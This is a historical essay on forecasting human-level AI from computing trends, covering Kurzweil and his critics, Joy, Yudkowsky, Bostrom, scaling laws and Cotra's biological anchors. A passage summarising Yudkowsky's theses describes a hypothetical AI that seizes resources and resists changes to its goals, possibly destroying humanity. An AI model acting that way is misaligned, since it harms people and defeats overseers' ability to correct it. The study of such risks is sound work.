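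Nordmann made a stronger case when he criticized applying Moore's law to other fields. Brain interfaces let people send 2 bits a minute to a computer in 2002 and 40 by 2006. Enthusiasts projected that such interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that they ignored how much concentration each bit required. In 2021 researchers at Stanford University and their colleagues reported that a paralyzed man could type 90 characters a minute by imagining handwriting. This was a great advance, but it was still several times slower than ordinary speech.

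The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar point about the choice of trends in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He observed that Kurzweil would plot almost anything on a logarithmic scale, while progress in transportation and energy seemed to have slowed. Because Aaronson named the missing trends, his criticism can be tested. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a LessWrong post, accused Kurzweil of cherry-picking without naming any missing trends, and a commenter replied that such a complaint was much less useful if it wasn't specific. Examples like Aaronson's count against a law covering all technology, but not against the record for computers.

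Even a perfect hardware curve would not show that software was improving. Lanier saw computers getting bigger and faster, but did not think it followed that computer science was improving exponentially. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", as AI Impacts quotes him, and in his reply to Modis he offered evidence that software was improving too. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Better processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

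This was strong evidence against the claim that software never improves. But the programmers were finding faster ways to solve a problem they could already state and solve. In 2008 nobody could specify in nearly as much detail what a program with human-level intelligence had to do. Aaronson mainly objected that researchers still could not answer much easier questions that they would probably have to answer first. He guessed that human-level AI would take many centuries or even millennia, though he allowed for surprises.

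That guess now looks far too long. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Yudkowsky argued that Moore's law could not predict when AI would arrive, but that Aaronson was treating his ignorance of how to build it as evidence that it was far away. He wrote that some inventions had looked fifty years away when they were only five. On this view, the unsolved software problem should have made forecasters less certain about the date, but should not necessarily have led them to predict a later one.

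Vinge had also taken the possibility of failure seriously. His *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005) included a scenario called "Legacy Software Forever", in which hardware growth levels off. In a comment printed with Modis's chapter, he joked that without a Singularity, people might finally have time to sort out all their old software.

### Kurzweil's marks for himself

Kurzweil also cited his record as a forecaster, mainly his predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In early 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong. By that count, 94 percent were correct or essentially correct.

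The science journalist John Rennie examined these claims in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). He complained that many predictions were too loosely worded to score. For instance, Kurzweil had said in 2005 that computers would be so small by 2010 that they would disappear. This was wrong if he meant it literally, and if he meant only that small devices would do the work of computers, many such devices were already on sale in 2005.

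Kurzweil's full analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, gave different totals for the same book and year. He counted 147 predictions, over a third more than before, and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, for a score of 86 percent. Even the number of predictions therefore depended on how he divided up his sentences.

Kurzweil's assessment of his predictions also depended on how he read particular words. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted music players clipped to clothes. He had also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common. He first told Anissimov that many, if not most, semiconductors were already three-dimensional. In the full analysis he claimed this only for certain sensors and similar devices, and he cited a forecast that one leading type of three-dimensional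 chip would make up 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015.

Rennie also asked how difficult the successful predictions had been. Kurzweil's admirers praised him for foreseeing in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks for information and shopping. But people in France were already doing so in the 1980s, on almost three million terminals connected to the Minitel network. A high score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill if other people could have made the same predictions.

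Kurzweil was not the only forecaster to rate his own predictions highly. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines rated 66 percent of his team's forecasts correct and another 22 percent essentially correct, for a total of 88 percent, slightly above Kurzweil's 86 percent. Kurzweil's figure spread widely. The programmer Dan Luu notes in *Futurist Predictions* that those who repeated it included Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, independent estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy have been much lower.

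Critics had expected Kurzweil to be wrong about software, but some of his mistakes were elsewhere. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Assessing Kurzweil*, who had helped grade the predictions, thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech recognition and translation did arrive, though later than he predicted. In biology, he forecast in 2009 that technology could return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* observes that this doesn't seem to have happened.

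Rennie's criticism is about evidence, because predictions that almost any outcome would satisfy can't show how reliable a method is. It does not apply to Kurzweil's more specific forecasts. His price-performance curve gives a number for every year, and he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

### "The rapture for nerds"

Much of the criticism compared belief in the Singularity with religion. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod had called it "the rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven at the end of the world. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special issue on the Singularity titled "The Rapture of the Geeks", as Mirsky (2008) noted in *One Singular Sensation*, a *Scientific American* podcast. The science writer John Horgan contributed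 its lead article. In a passage reproduced on Andrew Sullivan's blog, Horgan concluded that the Singularity was a religious rather than a scientific vision, and that scientists and engineers had more urgent problems to work on. In 2009 he called it an "apocalyptic cult masquerading as science", as Zimmer (2011) quotes in *Brain Cuttings*.

The comparison describes why people might want to believe in the Singularity. It does not show that they are wrong, since people can hope for something that will happen. As separate evidence for doubt, Horgan (2008) reported in *The Consciousness Conundrum* that neuroscientists found the predictions naive. The Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, for example, stressed that every brain is unique and constantly changes. This is a serious objection to Kurzweil's plan to build AI by copying the brain, and an even stronger one to his hope of uploading people's minds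 into computers. It has less force against AI built in other ways.

Glenn Zorpette, the executive editor of IEEE Spectrum, also mixed the two kinds of criticism in *Waiting for the Rapture* (2008). He wrote that a journalist could question Kurzweil's belief in indefinite life "because we all know it's wrong", which is not an argument. But he also noticed that believers expected the technology just in time to save their own lives. That is a good reason to check whether hope influenced their dates, but it does not discredit the measurements of computing power. Zorpette thought that a machine would eventually reproduce everything the brain does, and he disagreed mainly about how long it would take.

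In *Singularity Ramblings, Eddie in NYC*, the novelist and mathematician Rudy Rucker raised his own technical doubts about Vinge's idea that machines would set off a chain reaction by designing better machines. Yet in Gizmodo's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker*, he called the religious jibe "a defensive move" by people who used it to present believers as misfits hoping for the end of the world. He admitted that he too had been annoyed to see a "middle-brow popularizer" like Kurzweil write a bestseller on the subject.

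A few reviewers kept their dislike of the book apart from their judgment of the forecast. The Australian economist John Quiggin joked about the private planet he would design after the Singularity. Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, also made fun of Kurzweil's claim that supplements had kept his biological age at 40, since he looked to be in his early fifties in the jacket photograph. But Quiggin thought the argument from Moore's law deserved a serious answer. The science writer Carl Zimmer went to a Singularity conference, where believers wore lapel pins with the letter S, and was tempted to reject the whole thing as half-baked science fiction. Instead, he went to see what researchers were actually doing.

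## How AI risk researchers first used and then disowned the curves, 2000 to 2014

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, accepted the trends that Kurzweil's critics attacked, and they frightened him. In his *Wired* magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could wipe out humanity.

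### Joy's warning

Joy's unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference and Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, but Kurzweil, an inventor he respected, told him that they might arrive soon. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the danger.

Until 1999, Joy expected Moore's law to run into physical limits around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, persuaded him that the trend could last another 30 years. He wrote that by 2030 people would probably be able to mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec".

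A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, so Joy was assuming a doubling every 18 months. Kurzweil's formula gives about a billionfold increase over the same 30 years. Joy's assumption has been more accurate so far. It implies a gain of about 100,000 times by 2025. The best gaming card of that year provided about 170,000 times as many calculations per dollar as Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000, though only in 8-bit arithmetic. But Joy expected the gain to come from molecular circuits, and chipmakers achieved it with silicon.

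Joy did not estimate the brain's computing power himself, but relied on others' predictions that computers would reach human level in about 30 years. He had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, because software was so fragile. Lanier cited bad software as a reason to doubt that the Singularity was coming. Joy had spent his career trying to make software reliable, and its flaws led him to expect that the future would go worse than the optimists imagined.

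His reasons for expecting disaster had little to do with hardware trends. One came from Moravec's later book *Robot*. Moravec wrote that when a land bridge joined the Americas, slightly more efficient northern mammals displaced almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, superior robots would do the same to people by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Moravec thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' industries.

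Another reason came from a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski argued that people would hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines made better ones, until society depended on them so much that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski's crimes insane but saw some merit in this reasoning.

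Joy worried most about self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine that copies itself can spread out of control. A small group with the right knowledge might be able to make one. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue some kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. He admitted that relinquishment would be harder to enforce for commercial technologies than for military ones.

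Conference organizers often paired Joy, as the pessimist, with Kurzweil, as the optimist. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil rejected relinquishment but wrote that he usually ended up defending Joy's view that the technologies were feasible. When a Nobel laureate said that nobody would see self-replicating nanomachines for a hundred years, Kurzweil replied that a century of progress at the current rate would take only 25 years. The reply relied on his disputed claim about paradigm shifts, not on his computing data. Those 25 years have now passed without the free-living replicators that Joy feared.

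Kurzweil and Joy shared a forecast but disagreed about how to respond to it. Even Kurzweil gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through", an estimate Joy did not find encouraging.

### Doublings that take half as long

Some enthusiasts had already used Moore's law to argue for a much more sudden change. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, wrote to a mailing list for people interested in future technology to announce a web page called "Staring Into the Singularity." Yudkowsky (1996) said the page included an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

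The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, quotes the page's argument. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the two years' work after that in six months, and so on. The waits add up to four years:

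2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

After four years, the speed is infinite. Solomonoff had reached a similar infinity in 1985 by modeling a growing number of artificial researchers. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021.

The economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected on the mailing list that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power doubles every two years of "subjective" time, meaning time as the researchers experience it. Past data cannot settle the second point, because human researchers have always thought at about the same speed. A doubling every two calendar years and a doubling every two subjective years therefore fit the record equally well.

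Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded that his scenario did not describe "a plausible situation". He had no grounds for assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He said he had meant only to illustrate how feedback speeds things up.

Yudkowsky was no more cautious about dates after he gave up the hardware argument. He thought he could create an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years if he had a computer as powerful as the brain and help on the scale of the Manhattan Project. With much less computing power, it might take ten. He believed the world already had enough hardware and lacked only the software, so his forecast no longer depended on the chip trend continuing.

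Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* proposed an institution for reaching the Singularity, and in July 2000 he helped create one, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The EA Forum (2022) lists him, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins as founders. The Institute initially planned to build a self-improving AI itself.

Yudkowsky later changed his mind about much of this. On his website, he describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". He came to focus on the goals of a self-improving AI. He argued that a mind able to modify itself precisely would tend to keep the goals it started with, so the goals of the first such mind might determine the future.

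### Three schools

By 2007 Yudkowsky wanted to separate this argument from Kurzweil's. In his essay on three views of the Singularity, he gave each view a moderate "core" claim and a "strong" claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests. | Technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new inventions, including AI. |
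| Event horizon (Vinge) | Smarter-than-human minds will make the future stranger than most science fiction. | Nobody can predict anything about the future after such minds appear. |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can design minds that are smarter still. | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence rises very fast to far above the human level. |

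The three core claims support one another, and a person can believe all of them, but the strong claims contradict one another. Extending a smooth curve beyond the arrival of superhuman AI means predicting the results of superhuman decisions, which is impossible if the strong event-horizon claim is true. That claim also rules out predicting an intelligence explosion, and an intelligence explosion would break the smooth curve.

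Kurzweil's dates have this problem. He expected human-level machines in 2029 but used the same hardware trend to calculate a date of 2045 for the Singularity, which assumes that sixteen years of research by such machines would not change the trend. He could answer that his curve already bends upward because better tools speed up progress, but he fitted that bend to a century in which humans did the research.

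Yudkowsky also complained about people who dismissed the whole subject as "geek religion" without understanding any of the three arguments. People often confused his views with Kurzweil's, too. John Horgan, who had called the Singularity a religious vision, interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan recalled that the interview went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

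### Moore's law as "a red herring"

In December 2008, Yudkowsky called Moore's law "a red herring" in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He did not believe anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive, or that AI depended on its continuing.

He also doubted that better computers sped up chip design as much as Kurzweil's explanation of the trend required. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, the doubling time might rise from 18 months to 19, and that if they had computers from 2018, it might fall to 17. He concluded that the feedback was weak.

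A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together at a modest extra cost, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. His figures were guesses, and he asked people who worked at Intel to correct them.

The feedback would be strong, he argued, if the engineers themselves were software running on the chips they designed. Let s be the speed of computers, t calendar time and y the time that the engineers experience. In simplified units, Moore's law is

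s = e^y

For human engineers, y is the same as t, so growth is exponential. Engineers who run on the chips experience time at a rate proportional to s:

dy/dt = s = e^y

The solution is

s = 1/(C − t)

where C is the date at which speed becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and it restates the 1996 argument as an equation. Yudkowsky now presented it as an unrealistic illustration and pointed out that physical limits would prevent the infinity. A temporary obstacle, however, would barely delay such engineers. If they ran a thousand times faster than people and a problem held them up for ten years of their own time, the rest of the world would wait less than four days.

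Hanson was still not convinced. In the comments, he called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include.

Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) explained his objection to hardware forecasts more fully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He pointed out that supercomputers had reached Moravec's threshold early without producing human-level AI. Even if hardware were all that mattered, he wrote, the amount needed for human-level AI was far more uncertain than the hardware trend, and "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number".

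Yudkowsky's objection was a good reason not to trust an exact date, but it didn't make the trend useless. For any assumption about how much computing power is needed, a forecaster who knows how fast it is growing can still rule out some dates, or at least judge them less likely. The objection applies most strongly to forecasters who choose a single threshold, as Moravec and Kurzweil had done.

### Disclaimers and a new name

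Chalmers also thought software was the main obstacle, so hardware trends were a poor guide. His argument for an intelligence explosion had three steps: there will be human-level AI, it will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that will lead to AI far beyond human intelligence. He allowed centuries for the first step, so the argument could hold even if Kurzweil's dates were wrong by several generations.

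Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute went further in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), which appeared in the same book as Modis's chapter on S-curves. They wrote that they would not assume that Moore's law would continue, that hardware progress determines software progress, that technological trends are exponential, or even that AI progress would speed up. They argued that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that far more intelligent AI could well follow, and that this AI could destroy everything people value if left uncontrolled.

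A reader could therefore accept everything Modis had written about S-curves without rejecting the case for worrying about AI. But the word "Singularity" put many people off before they had considered that case. A staff member's 2012 post on LessWrong, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, described how a potential supporter sent a summary of the Institute's mission to an AI researcher, who replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves. The researcher had apparently not read the summary, which did not mention accelerating change. The staff member also wrote that the Institute's researchers tended to be "Moore's Law agnostics", and that a friend in Britain avoided the word "Singularity" when discussing AI risk because people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental".

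These are anecdotes, and some people who replied questioned what a new name would achieve. One reader had seen a prestigious academic dismiss the Institute because of its name. Another asked whether such a person would have taken it seriously under any name, since some of its ideas seemed more far-fetched than the Singularity. Others pointed out that the old name attracted clever people who enjoyed strange ideas, and that the Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, brought in much of its money.

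The post said that a name change within the next year was very unlikely, but in January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It had sold the Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped found, and agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) said that researchers had told it they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. The new name also suited its move toward technical research. MIRI did not mention Kurzweil's curves, and it kept its mission of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

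Nick Bostrom, who had made a hardware-based case for early superhuman AI in 1998, also distanced himself from the curves. He wrote on the first page of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) that the book was not about "exponential growth". He dropped the word "singularity" because people used it in too many senses and it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura". He kept Good's term, "intelligence explosion", and wrote that the case for taking it seriously did not need "curve-fitting exercises".

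The same chapter nevertheless begins with economic growth. Bostrom describes Hanson's estimates of how it sped up after the invention of farming and industry. Bostrom's first chart shows world economic output staying almost flat for thousands of years before rising sharply. He says he places little weight on this history. The chart's sharp bend proves little because the vertical axis is linear.

Bostrom also joked that the expected date of human-level AI had been pushed back one year every year since the 1940s. He suggested that forecasters favor a date twenty years away because it is close enough to attract attention but far enough away to leave time for unknown breakthroughs, and because they may have retired by then. Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept to his prediction of 2029 since 1999.

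AI risk researchers had trouble distancing themselves from the word "singularity". In a later critique, the philosopher David Thorstad lists both Chalmers and Bostrom as defenders of "the singularity hypothesis".

### A danger without a date

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky reduced the argument that had replaced the curves to four claims. One, the intelligence explosion thesis, is that an AI could improve itself too quickly for people to react. Another, the orthogonality thesis, is that an intelligent machine can have almost any goal. For example, if a machine can work out which actions would produce the most paperclips, its designers can make it pursue paperclips skillfully just by having it carry out those actions.

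The complexity of value thesis is that no simple instruction, such as "make humans happy", captures everything people care about. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to acquire energy and materials and to prevent changes to its goals. An AI could therefore destroy humanity by using the resources people need for something else, even if it didn't hate anyone.

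These claims, if true, apply equally to an AI built in ten years and one built in 200. They also avoid the strong event-horizon claim. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not predict its individual moves, but they could predict that it would win. Yudkowsky thought people might likewise foresee what a superhuman AI would achieve without knowing how it would do so.

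The intelligence explosion thesis is still a claim about growth, and much of the danger depends on that growth being fast. If AI improved slowly, people would have time to notice an AI with the wrong goals and correct it, at least while they could control it. Yudkowsky had stopped relying on Moore's law, but he still needed to know how much further improvement each improvement in an AI would make possible.

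He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The reaction was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same ratio, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds. Fermi could proceed safely because he understood the atoms. Someone who only extrapolated from earlier neutron readings could have caused a disaster.

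Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. If each improvement led to less than one further improvement of similar size, progress would fizzle out. If it led to slightly more than one, the economy would speed up gradually, perhaps until it doubled every few months. If it quickly led to many more, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky expected the explosion, partly because evolution had not taken longer and longer to produce each more intelligent human ancestor. But he admitted that nobody understood intelligence as well as Fermi had understood uranium. The comparison shows why a smooth record can mislead, but not which of the three outcomes is likely. Kurzweil had measurements for his curve, while Yudkowsky had none of an AI improving itself, because nobody had yet built one that could improve itself much.

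The new argument also could not show how urgent the problem was. If dangerous AI is 200 years away, a few scholars can work on it while everyone else waits for better evidence, but if it is ten years away, governments and companies may need to act before anyone understands it well. Chalmers gave better than even odds of human-level AI by 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it before about 2040. Rejecting hardware trends did not stop him from expecting it later than forecasters soon would, since by 2022 the consensus on Metaculus was 2029.

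Yudkowsky agreed that a date would be extremely useful but saw no reliable way to get one. "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" he wrote. He still had a best guess, which was 45 years earlier than that of Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, and the two were trying to work out why. Yudkowsky kept rejecting forecasts based on computing power, and in 2021 he used Moravec's example against researchers who had returned to comparing computers with the brain.

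## Brain comparisons return: training compute and biological anchors, 2018 to 2026

Kurzweil could show how much computing power $1,000 would buy, but he had no measurements of how much AI systems improved when developers used more computing power. By 2020 researchers had such measurements, and some forecasters who worried about AI went back to comparing computers with the brain.

The measurements come from neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train a network by running it on examples and adjusting the parameters slightly each time to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Unlike the speeds on Kurzweil's chart, this total doesn't depend on how fast the computer is, because a slow computer can do as many operations as a fast one by running longer.

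### Scaling laws

Language models learn to predict the next word of a text, and their "loss" measures how badly they do it. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Some of the trends the team fitted held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

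Developers can test such a law by training small models and using them to predict the loss of a large one. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, its main model of 2023, and accurately predicted its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind fitted a fuller formula:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of word fragments in the training text, and training takes about 6 · N · D operations. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion fragments, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.00. With the same compute, a model of 50 billion parameters trained on about a trillion fragments would have reached 1.96. This is a small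 example of algorithmic progress, which lets developers get better results from the same compute.

Scaling laws relate compute to loss, but a forecaster still has to decide how low the loss must be before a model can do a job such as a scientist's. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to answer that without biology in their "Direct Approach", which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, built into a forecasting model. The lower a model's loss, the more of its text a judge must read to tell it from a person's. If the judge could not tell them apart over the length of a scientific paper, the model could presumably write one. This gives an upper bound on the training compute needed, since a model might become useful long before it could imitate people that well.

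### The growth of training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) had already measured how fast developers were increasing training compute. It plotted well-known systems from AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in 2017. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. A two-year doubling time would have produced a sevenfold increase.

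The researchers estimated AlexNet's compute in two ways. They counted the operations needed to process 1.2 million images 90 times, which came to about 4.7 × 10^17. They also multiplied the five or six days that AlexNet's two chips ran by an assumed speed of a third of the chips' maximum, which gave about 5.0 × 10^17 operations.

Most of the growth came from developers paying to use more chips at once, so it depended on budgets as well as engineering. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the pace "astoundingly fast" and examined what would follow if it continued. It could not continue for long. If compute grows tenfold a year and a dollar buys 40 percent more of it each year, costs rise about sevenfold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 million in 2018 would have cost $17 billion in 2023 and $820 billion in 2025.

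The growth did slow. OpenAI's line ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, an exceptional amount for its time. GPT-3 used only about twice as many nearly three years later. The largest known training run by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. If the 3.4-month doubling time had lasted until Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would have used about 50,000 times as many operations as Grok 4's did.

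Training compute for leading language models has still grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives about the same fivefold growth. Kurzweil's formula implies that computing power per dollar should have been doubling every 11 months by 2023, but Epoch AI's figure implies a doubling every 1.7 years. Training compute grew faster than his curve anyway because companies spent so much more.

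Spending cannot keep growing at that rate. Epoch AI points out that the top AI companies have been able to expand faster than the world's supply of AI chips, partly because other companies own most of those chips. Once the top companies own a much larger share, their growth will depend more on total production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of training compute.

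The LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* considers a harsher case, in which spending stops rising after 2028 and compute grows only as fast as chips improve, or about 1.4-fold a year. The post estimates that training systems will become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050.

### Six estimates of what it takes to train a mind

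In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a 169-page draft report that combined trends like these with estimates from biology. She wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander explained her method step by step in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

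Cotra used Carlsmith's work to set her central estimate of the brain's computation at 10^15 operations per second. Based on comparisons between evolved and engineered systems, she assumed that an AI would need about ten times as much, or 10^16. A neural network running at that speed would have roughly 10^15 parameters, several thousand times as many as GPT-3.

She then needed to know how much compute it would take to train such a network. That depends on what she called the horizon, the time it takes to tell whether a change to the network has improved it. The result of a move in a simple game may be clear within seconds, while the result of starting a company may take years. She made one estimate for each of three horizons and added three that did not depend on the size of the network. Each of the six is a "biological anchor", an estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI based on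 a biological quantity.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes as much computing as a brain does while growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network gets feedback within hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network gets feedback after years | 10^36 | 15% |
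| Genome | The network has as many parameters as the human genome has information | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computing as all nervous systems have ever done | 10^41 | 10% |

The lifetime figure multiplies 10^15 operations per second by the billion seconds in 32 years. GPT-3 had already used about a third of that computation in training without being transformative, and Cotra used a much higher value, about 10^28, in her forecast. For evolution, she multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals and 10^5 operations per second per animal. This treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm so common that other animals hardly change the total. Her weights on the anchors add up to 90 percent, and she left the rest for the possibility that none of them was right.

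Next she estimated when anyone could afford the training. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, so 10^33 operations would have cost $10^16, far more than the world's yearly economic output. She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the compute required every two to three years. She also expected spending on the most expensive training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the gross domestic product of the richest country.

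A simplified version of her model shows how the curves meet. Let t be the number of years after 2020, and let algorithms also halve the requirement every 2.5 years. In dollars, the medium-horizon anchor then gives

cost = 10^16 · 2^(−t/2.5) · 2^(−t/2.5)

budget = 10^9 · 2^((t − 5)/2)

The two are equal when t is about 20, so somebody could afford the training around 2040. Cotra's full model gave a later date, partly because it included anchors that require more compute and assumed a limit on how much algorithms could improve. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

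Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, slowed economic growth and the fall in computing prices, and sped up algorithmic progress, all at the same time. The result seemed robust because the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but the faster algorithms offset some of the other changes.

### What Cotra took from Moravec and Kurzweil

All three forecasters estimated the brain's computing speed and extended a trend in computer prices to find the date when the two met.

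| | Moravec, 1988 | Kurzweil, 2001 and 2005 | Cotra, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain's speed, in operations per second | 10^13 | 2 × 10^16, later 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Computing needed | Enough to run one mind | Enough to run one mind | Enough to train one, from 10^24 to 10^41 operations |
| Computing power per dollar | Doubles every 18 months | Doubles ever faster | Doubles every 2.5 years |
| Buyer | A $10 million project, then the owner of a $1,000 computer | The owner of a $1,000 computer | The largest project anyone will pay for |
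| Software | Follows the hardware within decades | Comes from studying the brain | Comes from training, and needs half as much compute every 2 to 3 years |
| Forecast | Machines surpass people by 2038 | Human-level AI in 2029 | A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 |

Cotra's main addition was an estimate of the compute needed for training, which Moravec and Kurzweil had left out. She also plotted software progress as a separate curve, whereas they had described it in words. She gave a range of probabilities, which showed how unsure she was.

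Cotra's threshold was no more certain than theirs. The estimates in her table span 17 orders of magnitude, while Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing speed spans four. If the compute available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew 3.6-fold a year, it would take about 30 years to grow from her lowest estimate to her highest.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he agreed with most of the weaknesses that critics had named. He thought the anchors were useful for ruling out extreme views. For example, if developers will probably be able to match even the more demanding anchors this century, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is several centuries away.

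### Three factors and one graph

Yudkowsky replied to Cotra in December 2021 with an imaginary dialogue in which he argues first with Moravec and then with Open Philanthropy. He expanded his earlier objection to hardware forecasts to cover three factors: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, and a mistake about either of the others is enough to invalidate the predicted date.

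Yudkowsky thought Cotra's curve for algorithmic progress was far too smooth. He tested it against AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, programmers using the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with only 8 to 16 times its compute. He didn't believe they could have. Researchers in 2006 were only starting to find ways to train networks with many layers, and they had no standard method for using much more compute to get much better results.

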